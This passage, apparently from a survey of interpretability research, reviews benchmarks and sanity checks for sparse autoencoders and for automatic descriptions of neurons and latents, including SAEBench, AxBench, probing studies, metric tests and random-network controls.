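In another test, Claude read a description of what activates a unit and judged which words the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. This is good evidence because the SAE's training didn't use the latents' effects on the output.

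Claude's simulation scores also favoured latents over neurons, but the paper's appendix weakens this evidence. Half of the scored texts came from places where the unit was active. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the texts to match ordinary text, many latents' scores fell to almost zero, while neurons' scores changed less. They attribute this to latents being active so rarely that even a few false predictions of activity lower the score sharply.

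They also trained an SAE on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. The median simulation score was higher for this copy than for the trained network. Many of the copy's latents responded to a single word, which is easy to describe and predict. But human ratings favoured the trained network, and the accuracy of Claude's guesses about output words dropped to 50% for the shuffled one. It was therefore known from the start that a high simulation score was not evidence that an SAE had found something the network had learned.

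### One SAE against another

Within a year, researchers were mostly comparing SAEs with other SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight SAE designs that appeared in less than 15 months.

| Design | Published | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | October 2023 | penalise the sum of the activations |
| ReLU, updated | April 2024 | improved training procedure |
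| Gated | May 2024 | decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly |
| TopK | June 2024 | keep only the *k* largest activations for each input |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | set activations below a learned threshold to zero |
| BatchTopK | July 2024 | limit the average number of active latents, so that it can vary between inputs |
| P-annealing | July 2024 | change the penalty gradually so that it comes closer to counting active latents |
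| Matryoshka | December 2024 | make small groups of latents rebuild the input on their own, inside larger groups |

Researchers usually compared these designs on two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. The other number measures reconstruction, either by the squared error or by the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H* − *H*₀)

Here *H* is the network's normal prediction loss, *H*\* its loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, and *H*₀ its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the SAE recovers (3.2 − 8.0)/(3.0 − 8.0) = 96% of the loss. Researchers considered one design better than another if it recovered more of the loss at the same L0.

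This comparison takes little compute and needs no labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that description scores, by contrast, had often failed to separate the designs. But an SAE of unlimited size could achieve perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, without explaining anything, by having a separate latent for every possible input.

A less extreme failure, called feature absorption, occurs in practice. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for pigs and one for mammals must activate both whenever a pig is mentioned. If the mammal latent instead responds only to mammals other than pigs, one active latent is enough, and L0 improves. Similarly, a latent for words that start with S may respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. The description "words that start with S" would fit every top example, so only a test of precision, in the sense used here,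 would reveal the missed words.

### SAEBench's eight measures

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They gave every design the same training data in the same order and scored each SAE in eight ways:

- Loss recovered, as defined above.
- Automated interpretability: GPT-4o mini describes 1,000 latents, and a judge scores each description by detection on 14 texts.
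- Sparse probing: for a labelled concept, such as positive reviews, find the latent whose activation differs most between texts with and without it, and test how well that latent classifies new texts. There are 35 such tasks.
- Absorption: train a classifier to find the network's direction for each first letter, then measure how much of it comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. If the main latents contribute 6 and others 2, the absorption is 2/8, or 25%.
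- RAVEL: copy some of the latents for "Tokyo" into "Paris" so that the network places Paris in Japan, and check that it still says people there speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal: start with a classifier that confuses profession with gender, switch off the latents most related to gender, and see how much better it identifies the profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation: train a classifier for each of several classes and switch off the latents for one class. Only that class's classifier should get worse.
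- Unlearning: force latents related to biology to negative values whenever they activate, and check whether the network fails questions about dangerous biology but still answers others.

Only the automated interpretability measure uses descriptions, and it is lenient. Ten of the 14 texts the judge classifies are random, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would usually score 71%.

The rankings depended on the measure. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka, however, did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two tests that switch off latents. The largest ReLU SAEs had the highest sparse probing scores when more than 200 latents were active.

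Larger SAEs had higher description scores and better reconstruction, but for most designs they also had more absorption and were worse at removing spurious correlations. Individual latents therefore became easier to describe while the SAE as a whole became worse at keeping a concept in one latent, a decline that description scores alone would not have shown.

Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight measures into one score. The measures have different scales and amounts of noise, and users have different needs, so any weighting would be arbitrary. No single L0 was best for everything. Fewer active latents often made descriptions easier, while more improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

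The Matryoshka result is fairly convincing evidence of progress, because the design scored better on measures that its training did not directly optimise. SAEBench also did not simply favour its makers' work, since p-annealing, which Karvonen had helped develop, did badly on reconstruction. However, Neel Nanda worked on both Matryoshka SAEs and SAEBench, and Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations did not appear in the smaller model, Pythia-160M. A later section covers subsequent audits of how repeatable the benchmark's scores are.

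SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other. For sparse probing, it uses the weak baseline from 2023, a single number from the residual stream. This baseline averaged 0.65, and all the SAEs beat it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

### AxBench: prompts and averages

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs mainly with those simpler methods. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, all taken from automatic descriptions of SAE latents on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as texts without it. The test set also included difficult negatives, in which a related word had a different meaning.

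The simplest rival, difference in means, computes a direction **w** from labelled texts:

**w** = mean activations with the concept − mean activations without it.

Researchers detect the concept in new text by multiplying the activations by **w** and adding up the results. They steer the model towards the concept by adding a multiple of **w** to its activations while it generates text. The SAE method does the same with a latent's directions.

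The detection score is the AUC. For steering, a language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
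| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the network | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows use the same SAEs but choose latents differently. In the first, each latent was chosen by its description and often failed to detect texts written to match that description. Choosing latents by their activations on labelled texts raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAEs' poor detection came from using descriptions to choose latents. This is the closest the benchmark comes to testing descriptions, and they did badly. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions themselves,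 which tended to name particular words and miss broader ideas.

But detection was a weak test of the networks' inner workings. Counting words, which ignores the network, scored almost as well as the better latents, probably because the generated texts contained telltale words.

Using labelled texts to choose the SAE's latent slightly lowered its steering score. Prompting the model to mention a concept worked far better, and is easier than finding the right latent. The SAEs were at a small disadvantage on the smaller model because they had been trained on the version without instruction tuning. Difference in means beat them for 61.6% of concepts according to the paper's text, but 58.7% according to its table.

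In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought SAEs close to LoRA on AxBench by selecting and labelling latents with a supervised procedure. This supports the view that bad labels had held SAEs back. But SAEs still fall below prompting, judging by LoRA's score in the original table, and the procedure gives up one of their main attractions, that they need no labelled examples.

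### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on classification, where an advantage seemed most likely. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and learn fewer accidental patterns than one built on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two answers.

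SAE probes were compared with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. With so many SAEs and settings, one would probably score best on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to pick the best method from a "quiver" of them, then scored that method on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes in the quiver and compared the test scores.

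With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes lowered average performance slightly. Including them also didn't improve the average when there were as few as two training examples or when one answer was rare. SAE probes performed worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

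One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French texts. The description omitted this limitation.

An earlier report from Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues could partly reproduce it, but only against a weak baseline:

| Comparison | Tasks won by SAE probes |
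|---|---|
| Both methods use only the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probes use all tokens, the baseline only the last | 19.6% |
| Both can use all tokens | 8.7% |

The blog post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes repeated cases in which promising results "initially tricked" the researchers but disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline.

They also compared the eight SAE designs on these tasks. Although reconstruction had improved for more than a year, newer designs were only slightly better for probing, and the trend was not statistically significant.

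### Google DeepMind changes course

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on one practical task, detecting whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, and new harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful prompt.

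A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single SAE latent could fit the training data, and although about 20 together could, they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which avoided having to choose latents. This probe also did worse on the new prompts. The SAE had apparently discarded some of the information the task needed, so better descriptions could not have closed the whole gap.

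They also found a fault in the usual way of averaging description scores, which gives every latent the same weight. Suppose 99 latents score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, while one scores 0.5 and is active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.90, but the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.57, which better reflects the latents someone would see active in an ordinary text.

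The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing its own results and those of Kantamneni, Wu and others. Few critiques of feature descriptions have so clearly changed a group's research. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind project and the 113-dataset study, so the two findings are not fully independent. But Rajamanoharan had also led the work on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and had no obvious reason to want SAEs to fail.

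### Finding concepts that nobody has listed

Supporters of SAEs can reply that these comparisons don't test what SAEs are for. A probe or a difference in means needs labelled examples of a concept, so someone must already have thought of it. An SAE produces thousands of latents without labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for investigating unexplained behaviour and generating hypotheses.

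In the DeepMind project, for example, the team used SAE probes to find that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before the comparison, which slightly helped the linear probes because they might otherwise have relied on the same differences.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found problems in datasets by examining SAE latents. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Another responded to punctuation, which led them to find that AI-written texts in a different dataset ended in full stops more often than human ones. But they then found both problems with ordinary logistic regression, by looking at the texts on which the classifier responded most strongly. They grant that such a classifier reveals only one broad pattern at a time, while an SAE separates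 many.

The reply is reasonable, but it rests on examples. A fair test would give two groups the same unfamiliar dataset or model, give only one group an SAE, and count the faults each group finds in a fixed time. The SAE would also need to find most of the features present. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known.

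Discovery also depends on accurate descriptions far more than probing does, because a probe can use a latent whatever its label is. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A person searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

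## 2025: Testing the metrics themselves

By 2025, researchers scored descriptions in so many ways that results from different papers were hard to compare. When Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the evaluations of 19 studies into the notation of two lists, activations *a* and concept labels *c*, they found that most studies used one or two metrics and seldom justified the choice. Here are some of them:

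| Evaluation | Metric | Source of concept labels | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2015 | recall | crowd workers | whole image |
| Network Dissection | IoU | labelled dataset | pixel |
| Bills and colleagues | correlation, top-and-random sampling | language model | token |
| Bricken and colleagues | rank correlation, top-and-random sampling | language model | token |
| Huang and colleagues | F1 | generated sentences and a language model | whole text |
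| INVERT | AUC | labelled dataset | whole image |
| CoSy | AUC and MAD | prompts of an image generator | whole image |

In the pets example, a description that was too broad got perfect recall, and descriptions that were too narrow got perfect precision. Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into tests that work for any metric and any unit. They took the idea from the sanity checks for heat maps.

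### Deleting and adding labels

Both tests start with a unit and its correct concept. Suppose *m* of the *n* inputs contain the concept, so the list *c* has *m* ones. The researchers then damage this list in one of two ways:

- Missing labels: change each 1 to 0 with probability ½. About half the labels remain, as if someone had described a unit for cats as "black cats".
- Extra labels: change each 0 to 1 with probability *m*/(*n* − *m*). This doubles the number of labels on average, as if someone had described a unit for dogs as "animals".

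The damaged list is a worse description, so its score should be lower. For each unit, they compute

Δ*s* = *s*(*a*, damaged *c*) − *s*(*a*, *c*),

after rescaling the metric to run from 0 to 1. They count the share of units for which Δ*s* is below −0.001. A metric passes if this share is above 90% in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

The real units came from eight settings, including output neurons of image networks and GPT-2. This table gives the average share of real units whose score fell. "Inverse" means the unit's activity is treated as the prediction and the concept as the ground truth.

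| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | none |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | none |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | none |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | none |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | none |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | too broad |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | too broad |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | too broad |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | too broad |
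| Precision | 46% | 100% | too narrow |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | too narrow |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | too narrow |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | too narrow |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | both |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | both |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | both |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | depends on its settings |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | too broad, for very common concepts |

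AUC here is the probability that an input on which the feature is active has a higher concept value than one on which it is inactive. INVERT and CoSy instead use the probability that an input with the concept has a higher activation than one without it. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall as the cut-off for counting the concept as present falls.

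Four of the five metrics that passed form two closely related pairs. F1 equals 2 × IoU/(IoU + 1), so F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting the mean from each list of values.

F1 and IoU also passed less convincingly than correlation. Deleting half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of the output neurons of a network trained on Places365, but lowered correlation for 99%. In the two settings with hidden layers, where the correct concept is unknown, Oikarinen and colleagues treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct, which favours IoU and F1. Both metrics would still average above 90% without those two settings.

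Errors in real descriptions are seldom random, so the researchers repeated the tests on ImageNet with real categories. They replaced a class with the next broader category in the WordNet dictionary, or a broad category with its largest subclass. Some percentages changed a lot (balanced accuracy rose from 0% to 65% in the extra-labels test), but no metric switched between passing and failing.

### Why rare concepts break accuracy and AUC

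Suppose 100 of 100,000 photographs show beagles, and a unit has an activation of 1 on those 100 and 0 on the rest. The correct labels score 1 on every metric in the next table. Deleting half of the beagle labels leaves 50, while doubling them adds the label to 100 photographs without beagles. The last column repeats the doubling for a collection with 10,000 beagle photographs.

| Metric | Half deleted | Doubled | Doubled, common concept |
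|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 0.94 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is the share of all 100,000 photographs labeled correctly, and the doubled list mislabels only 100 of them. If γ is the share of inputs with the concept, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by γ, so the drop approaches zero as the concept gets rarer.

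AUC compares each of the 100 active photographs with each of the 99,900 inactive ones. All the active photographs have the label, but so do 100 of the inactive ones, and each resulting tie counts as half. AUC is therefore 1 − ½ × 100/99,900 = 0.9995, a drop of γ/(2(1 − γ)). (The drop in the paper's simulations is about 1.5 times as large as the paper's own formula implies, but it shrinks in the same way.) F1 and IoU ignore photographs with neither the concept nor an active unit, so they fall by the same amount however rare the concept is.

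Detection scoring is lenient when it uses equal numbers of active and inactive texts, because it then estimates balanced accuracy. If an ideal unit is active on a fraction γ of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labelled positive lowers its balanced accuracy by only γ/(2(1 − γ)). This drop is small for most SAE latents, which are rarely active.

### What top-and-random sampling does to correlation

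Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on all inputs. When they used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, the correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test.

The extra labels are on inputs that don't activate the unit, and those inputs appear only in the random half of the sample. If one input in 1,000 contains the concept, doubling the labels adds about one extra label per 1,000 inputs. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one with an extra label is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or 2.5%. In the simulation with ideal units, the score fell in 2.7% of trials. If one input in ten contains the concept, the chance is 93%, and the score fell in 93% of simulated trials.

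The 60% average also combines two different results. The score fell for 93–94% of units in the two settings with bird photographs, where every concept appears in at least 5% of images, and for 45–51% of units in the other six settings.

The same fault explains part of the gap that Huang and colleagues had found between simulation scores and F1. Researchers can oversample strong activations as long as they reweight the inputs afterwards, as Oikarinen and colleagues later did with human raters.

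### Units with known meanings

A metric can respond to damaged labels and still rank descriptions badly. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second test, mostly on output neurons, whose meanings are set by training. For a network with 1,000 classes, they scored every neuron against every class name, giving a million pairs, 1,000 of them correct. They sorted the pairs by score and used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to measure how well the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gives an AUPRC of 1, and a random ranking gives about 0.

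Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Accuracy scored 0.72, recall 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Rank correlation scored 0.09 because almost all inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, so most of the ranks reflect a meaningless order among those inputs. Anthropic's 2023 version of rank correlation, which used top-and-random sampling, scored 0.34.

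The results agree with the first tests but show smaller differences between the metrics. Precision and inverse balanced accuracy, which had failed, scored 0.80 and 0.81, about as well as F1. The source of the labels also mattered. For a vision transformer with both classes and broader categories, correlation scored 0.94 with ImageNet's labels but 0.70 with labels from SigLIP. That difference is larger than the average gap between correlation and accuracy.

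Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their checks as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. Cosine similarity passes, but its results can change when a constant is added to a neuron's activations. They tested this by adding 1 to every activation of a set of neurons trained to detect bird attributes. The next layer could cancel this constant, so it doesn't matter to the network. But the AUPRC of cosine similarity on these neurons dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 in the paper's table (the text gives 0.99 and 0.01), while the other metrics didn't change. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead.

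They also warn that output neurons may differ from the hidden units researchers usually want to describe. The arithmetic for rare concepts is the strongest part of their case because it doesn't depend on the kind of unit.

Ratings of top inputs and scores from generated inputs have opposite biases, so one remedy is to measure recall with raters and precision with generated inputs, then combine the two into an F1 score. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC, which passed the simulated tests. Combining recall with AUC didn't help because both metrics fail to detect the same error.

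### Descriptions of what a unit does

All 18 metrics score a description by what activates the unit. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue that a description should also predict how the unit changes the network's output, especially if someone wants to use it to steer the network. Huang and colleagues had already found that descriptions of activating text were poor guides to a neuron's effects.

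One of their examples is an SAE latent that activates on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Together, these two facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

They compared three sources of evidence for describing a unit, each of which went to GPT-4o mini:

- Activating texts, the usual method.
- Vocabulary projection: multiply the unit's direction by the matrix that the network uses to turn its last layer into scores for tokens. The highest and lowest results show which tokens the unit promotes and suppresses.
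- Token change: fix the unit at a high activation on 32 short random texts and find the tokens whose scores change most.

For one layer type in Gemma 2 2B, the last two needed 140 to 400 times less computation than the first, even when the first searched only 25,000 short texts.

Each description then faced two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones, and the description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the network continued prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplified the unit, and then did the same for two random units. GPT-4o mini read the description and chose the matching set of texts, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. Here are two of the sets of results for SAE latents, with margins of error of two to three points:

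| Evidence for the description | Llama 3.1 8B, input | Llama 3.1 8B, output | GPT-2 small, input | GPT-2 small, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Vocabulary projection | 20% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| Token change | 25% | 53% | 25% | 43% |
| All three, combined before describing | 63% | 52% | 60% | 47% |
| All three, descriptions joined | 39% | 56% | 42% | 47% |

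These figures, from the appendix of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' paper, don't support their claim that the output-based methods beat activating texts on the output test for all models and types of unit. For GPT-2 small, the three methods score about the same. The claim holds better for latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2, where vocabulary projection reached 57% and activating texts 49%.

The gain from combining the evidence is larger and more consistent, although longer descriptions may simply give Gemini more chances to write a sentence that activates the unit. The input test is also easy to pass because it compares average activations on generated and unrelated texts, much as MAD does. For a unit that responds to pets, the descriptions "dog" and "animal" could both pass.

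They also used the output-based methods on 1,850 "dead" latents, which had not activated on any text in Neuronpedia's collection. For each latent, they built 1,600 prompts from its descriptions and the tokens it promotes. These prompts activated 576 of the latents, including 423 that needed only a single token after the start-of-text marker. The collection had therefore missed some inputs that activate these latents. But the experiment had no control with random tokens, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

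### Four scores instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose scoring each description in four ways, three for what activates the unit and one for its effect:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts that match the description. The score is |2 × AUC − 1|, where AUC is the probability that one of these texts activates the unit more than a random natural text.
- Responsiveness: the language model rates natural texts as containing the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The partial cases are left aside, and the formula for clarity then compares the other two groups.
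- Purity: sort the same natural texts by activation. At each text that contains the concept, calculate the share of texts up to that point that contain it, then average these shares.
- Faithfulness: amplify or reverse the unit at several strengths while the network writes. If *R*₀ is the share of texts containing the concept with the unit set to zero, and *R* is the highest share at any strength, the score is (*R* − *R*₀)/(1 − *R*₀), or zero if this is negative.

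If the concept appears in 10% of texts with the unit set to zero and in 40% at the best strength, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. Taking the best of several strengths raises the score by chance, so values near zero mean little.

Used together, clarity and purity can detect both descriptions that are too broad and descriptions that are too narrow. One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described only as "belt". Its clarity was low because most sentences about belts don't activate it, but its purity was high because the texts that do activate it mention a belt. For a unit with several unrelated meanings, a description of just one of them can have high clarity but low purity. In the terms of Oikarinen and colleagues, clarity is a rescaled inverse AUC and purity is close to inverse AUPRC.

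Because the formula takes an absolute value, AUCs of 0.9 and 0.1 both give a clarity of 0.8. This lets the score cover neurons that represent a concept with negative activations, but it has the drawback that a description of what switches a unit off can score as well as a description of what switches it on.

Puri and colleagues applied the four scores to Transluce's descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the average description, and lower purity. The researchers suggest that training the explainer on simulation scores favoured clarity over responsiveness and purity.

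They also compared four ways of describing SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B:

| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's descriptions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words, found by counting | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary projection | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Their own, from activating texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

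Vocabulary projection had the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity, which fits the argument for describing inputs and outputs separately. The last method's success is weaker evidence because Puri and colleagues had used FADE to improve its prompt. Counting words, a baseline that few papers on descriptions include, did about as well as Neuronpedia's language model on two scores and better on a third.

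Some of Puri and colleagues' results contradict earlier ones. In SAEBench, larger SAEs had higher description scores, but in their tests all four scores fell when the SAE grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, with clarity dropping from 0.57 to 0.46. SAEBench's lenient detection test may explain the difference. Puri and colleagues also found that giving the explainer numerical activations worked slightly better than marking the active words, the opposite of what Choi and colleagues had reported.

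FADE depends heavily on the language model that rates the texts. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of texts without the concept and 79% of those that clearly contained it. Faithfulness also can't measure a unit that suppresses a concept, and the procedure doesn't check whether the network still writes sensible text when a unit is amplified.

### What later papers used

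Researchers have adopted these recommendations unevenly. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a method that writes descriptions in a structured language instead of free English, reports all four FADE scores alongside detection. *NeuronScope* uses correlation on held-out text, though that choice could have come from OpenAI's simulation score. Yan and colleagues use a definition from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, but the same three researchers wrote both papers.

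*LINE* gives the clearest sign of influence. The method chooses descriptions with a formula designed to suit CoSy's AUC and MAD. For the neurons it describes, these two metrics agree only weakly with correlation, and a simpler version without the repeated revisions sometimes scores higher on correlation. The paper suggests that future versions could aim for the metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues recommend.

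Other papers kept the older scores. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares a new vision method with six others on two scores. The first is CLIP-Dissect's similarity to class names, and the second is the average rate at which a description's concept activates the neuron. The second score resembles precision, so a narrow description could do well on it.

A sound metric also needs enough data. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) correlates predicted and real activations of vision SAEs using only ten held-out images per latent. With ten images, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a description with a real but moderate correlation would often look no better than chance.

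*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which studies models that control robots, scores each description on about 24 video clips using AUC and rank correlation, neither of which passed the checks. It also scores shuffled descriptions as a control. The real descriptions had a higher AUC than the shuffled ones in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.17 on average. One description scored 0.97, but the shuffled ones scored 0.92 on the same clips because other units on that task had similar descriptions.

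## 2025–2026: Scores for random networks and unread descriptions

Oikarinen and colleagues had tested metrics by damaging the concept labels and checking whether the score fell. Three other studies each removed something else that a score should depend on. Heap and colleagues used an untrained network, Korznikov and colleagues left parts of the SAE untrained, and Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, left out the description.

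### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each network:

- Trained: the ordinary network.
- Fully randomised: random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as in each trained matrix.
- Randomised except for the embeddings: the same, but the network keeps the trained vectors that represent tokens at its input and output.
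- Step 0: the network's actual starting weights, before any training.
- Noise control: the trained network, but each token enters as a fresh random vector every time it appears.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which tests whether marked words fit a description. Heap and colleagues plot the scores as curves, without a table. The curves for the three random networks lie close to the curve for the trained network and far from the curve for the noise control, which scored poorly. Results were similar with detection, with SAEs of other sizes, and with SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

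The noise control suggests why random networks score so well. The control has trained weights, but the word "tasks" gets a different vector each time it appears, so no latent can learn to respond to it. In a random network, "tasks" always gets the same vector, and random layers don't erase that regularity. Suppose the activations are a sum of concept directions, **x** = *D***z**, where the columns of *D* are the directions and **z** gives how strongly each concept is present. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix *W* gives *W***x** = (*WD*)**z**. This changes the directions but leaves **z** the same, so the same few concepts are present and an SAE can still try to recover them.

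Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through a small random network with such a step. SAEs could still reconstruct the outputs from few latents, and they did almost as well when the input was pure noise. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve structure already in the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

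As a check on the metric, they trained a tiny SAE on Pythia-1B, with twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions instead of 64 times as many, and four active at once instead of 32. It reconstructed the activations much less well than the larger SAE, but its description scores were about the same. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has captured most of what is in a layer.

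### Latents for single words

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents of random networks were simpler, so they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. If *pₜ* is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log₂ *pₜ*.

A latent that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight words has an entropy of 3.

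Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in trained networks but stayed low in random networks. In Pythia-6.9B, latents of the random networks tended to score worse when they responded to more tokens. The trained network also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which means one description correctly covered many different words. The average score does not show this difference between trained and random networks.

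In the trained version of the largest model, a latent in layer 8 is active on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. In a randomised version, a latent in layer 24 is active on the word "tasks", and Llama described it as "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". That is probably too broad, but fuzzing would seldom reveal the error, because the words marked in inactive texts are rarely synonyms of "task". Another random latent is active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but its description, about people or things that have authority over something, is wrong. A single word would have correctly described each of these two random latents.

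Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made a similar point about the first version of the paper. The thread also quotes the 2023 control by Bricken and colleagues. Many latents in that control responded to single words, while the rest were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code and similar text, and the researchers found no interpretation of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a network's activations more structure than the text alone provides.

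Trained networks also have single-token latents. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million latents from five models and finds that the single-token ones are concentrated in the first layer and become much rarer with scale. A high average score in an early layer is therefore especially weak evidence of learning.

### From a claim about SAEs to a claim about scores

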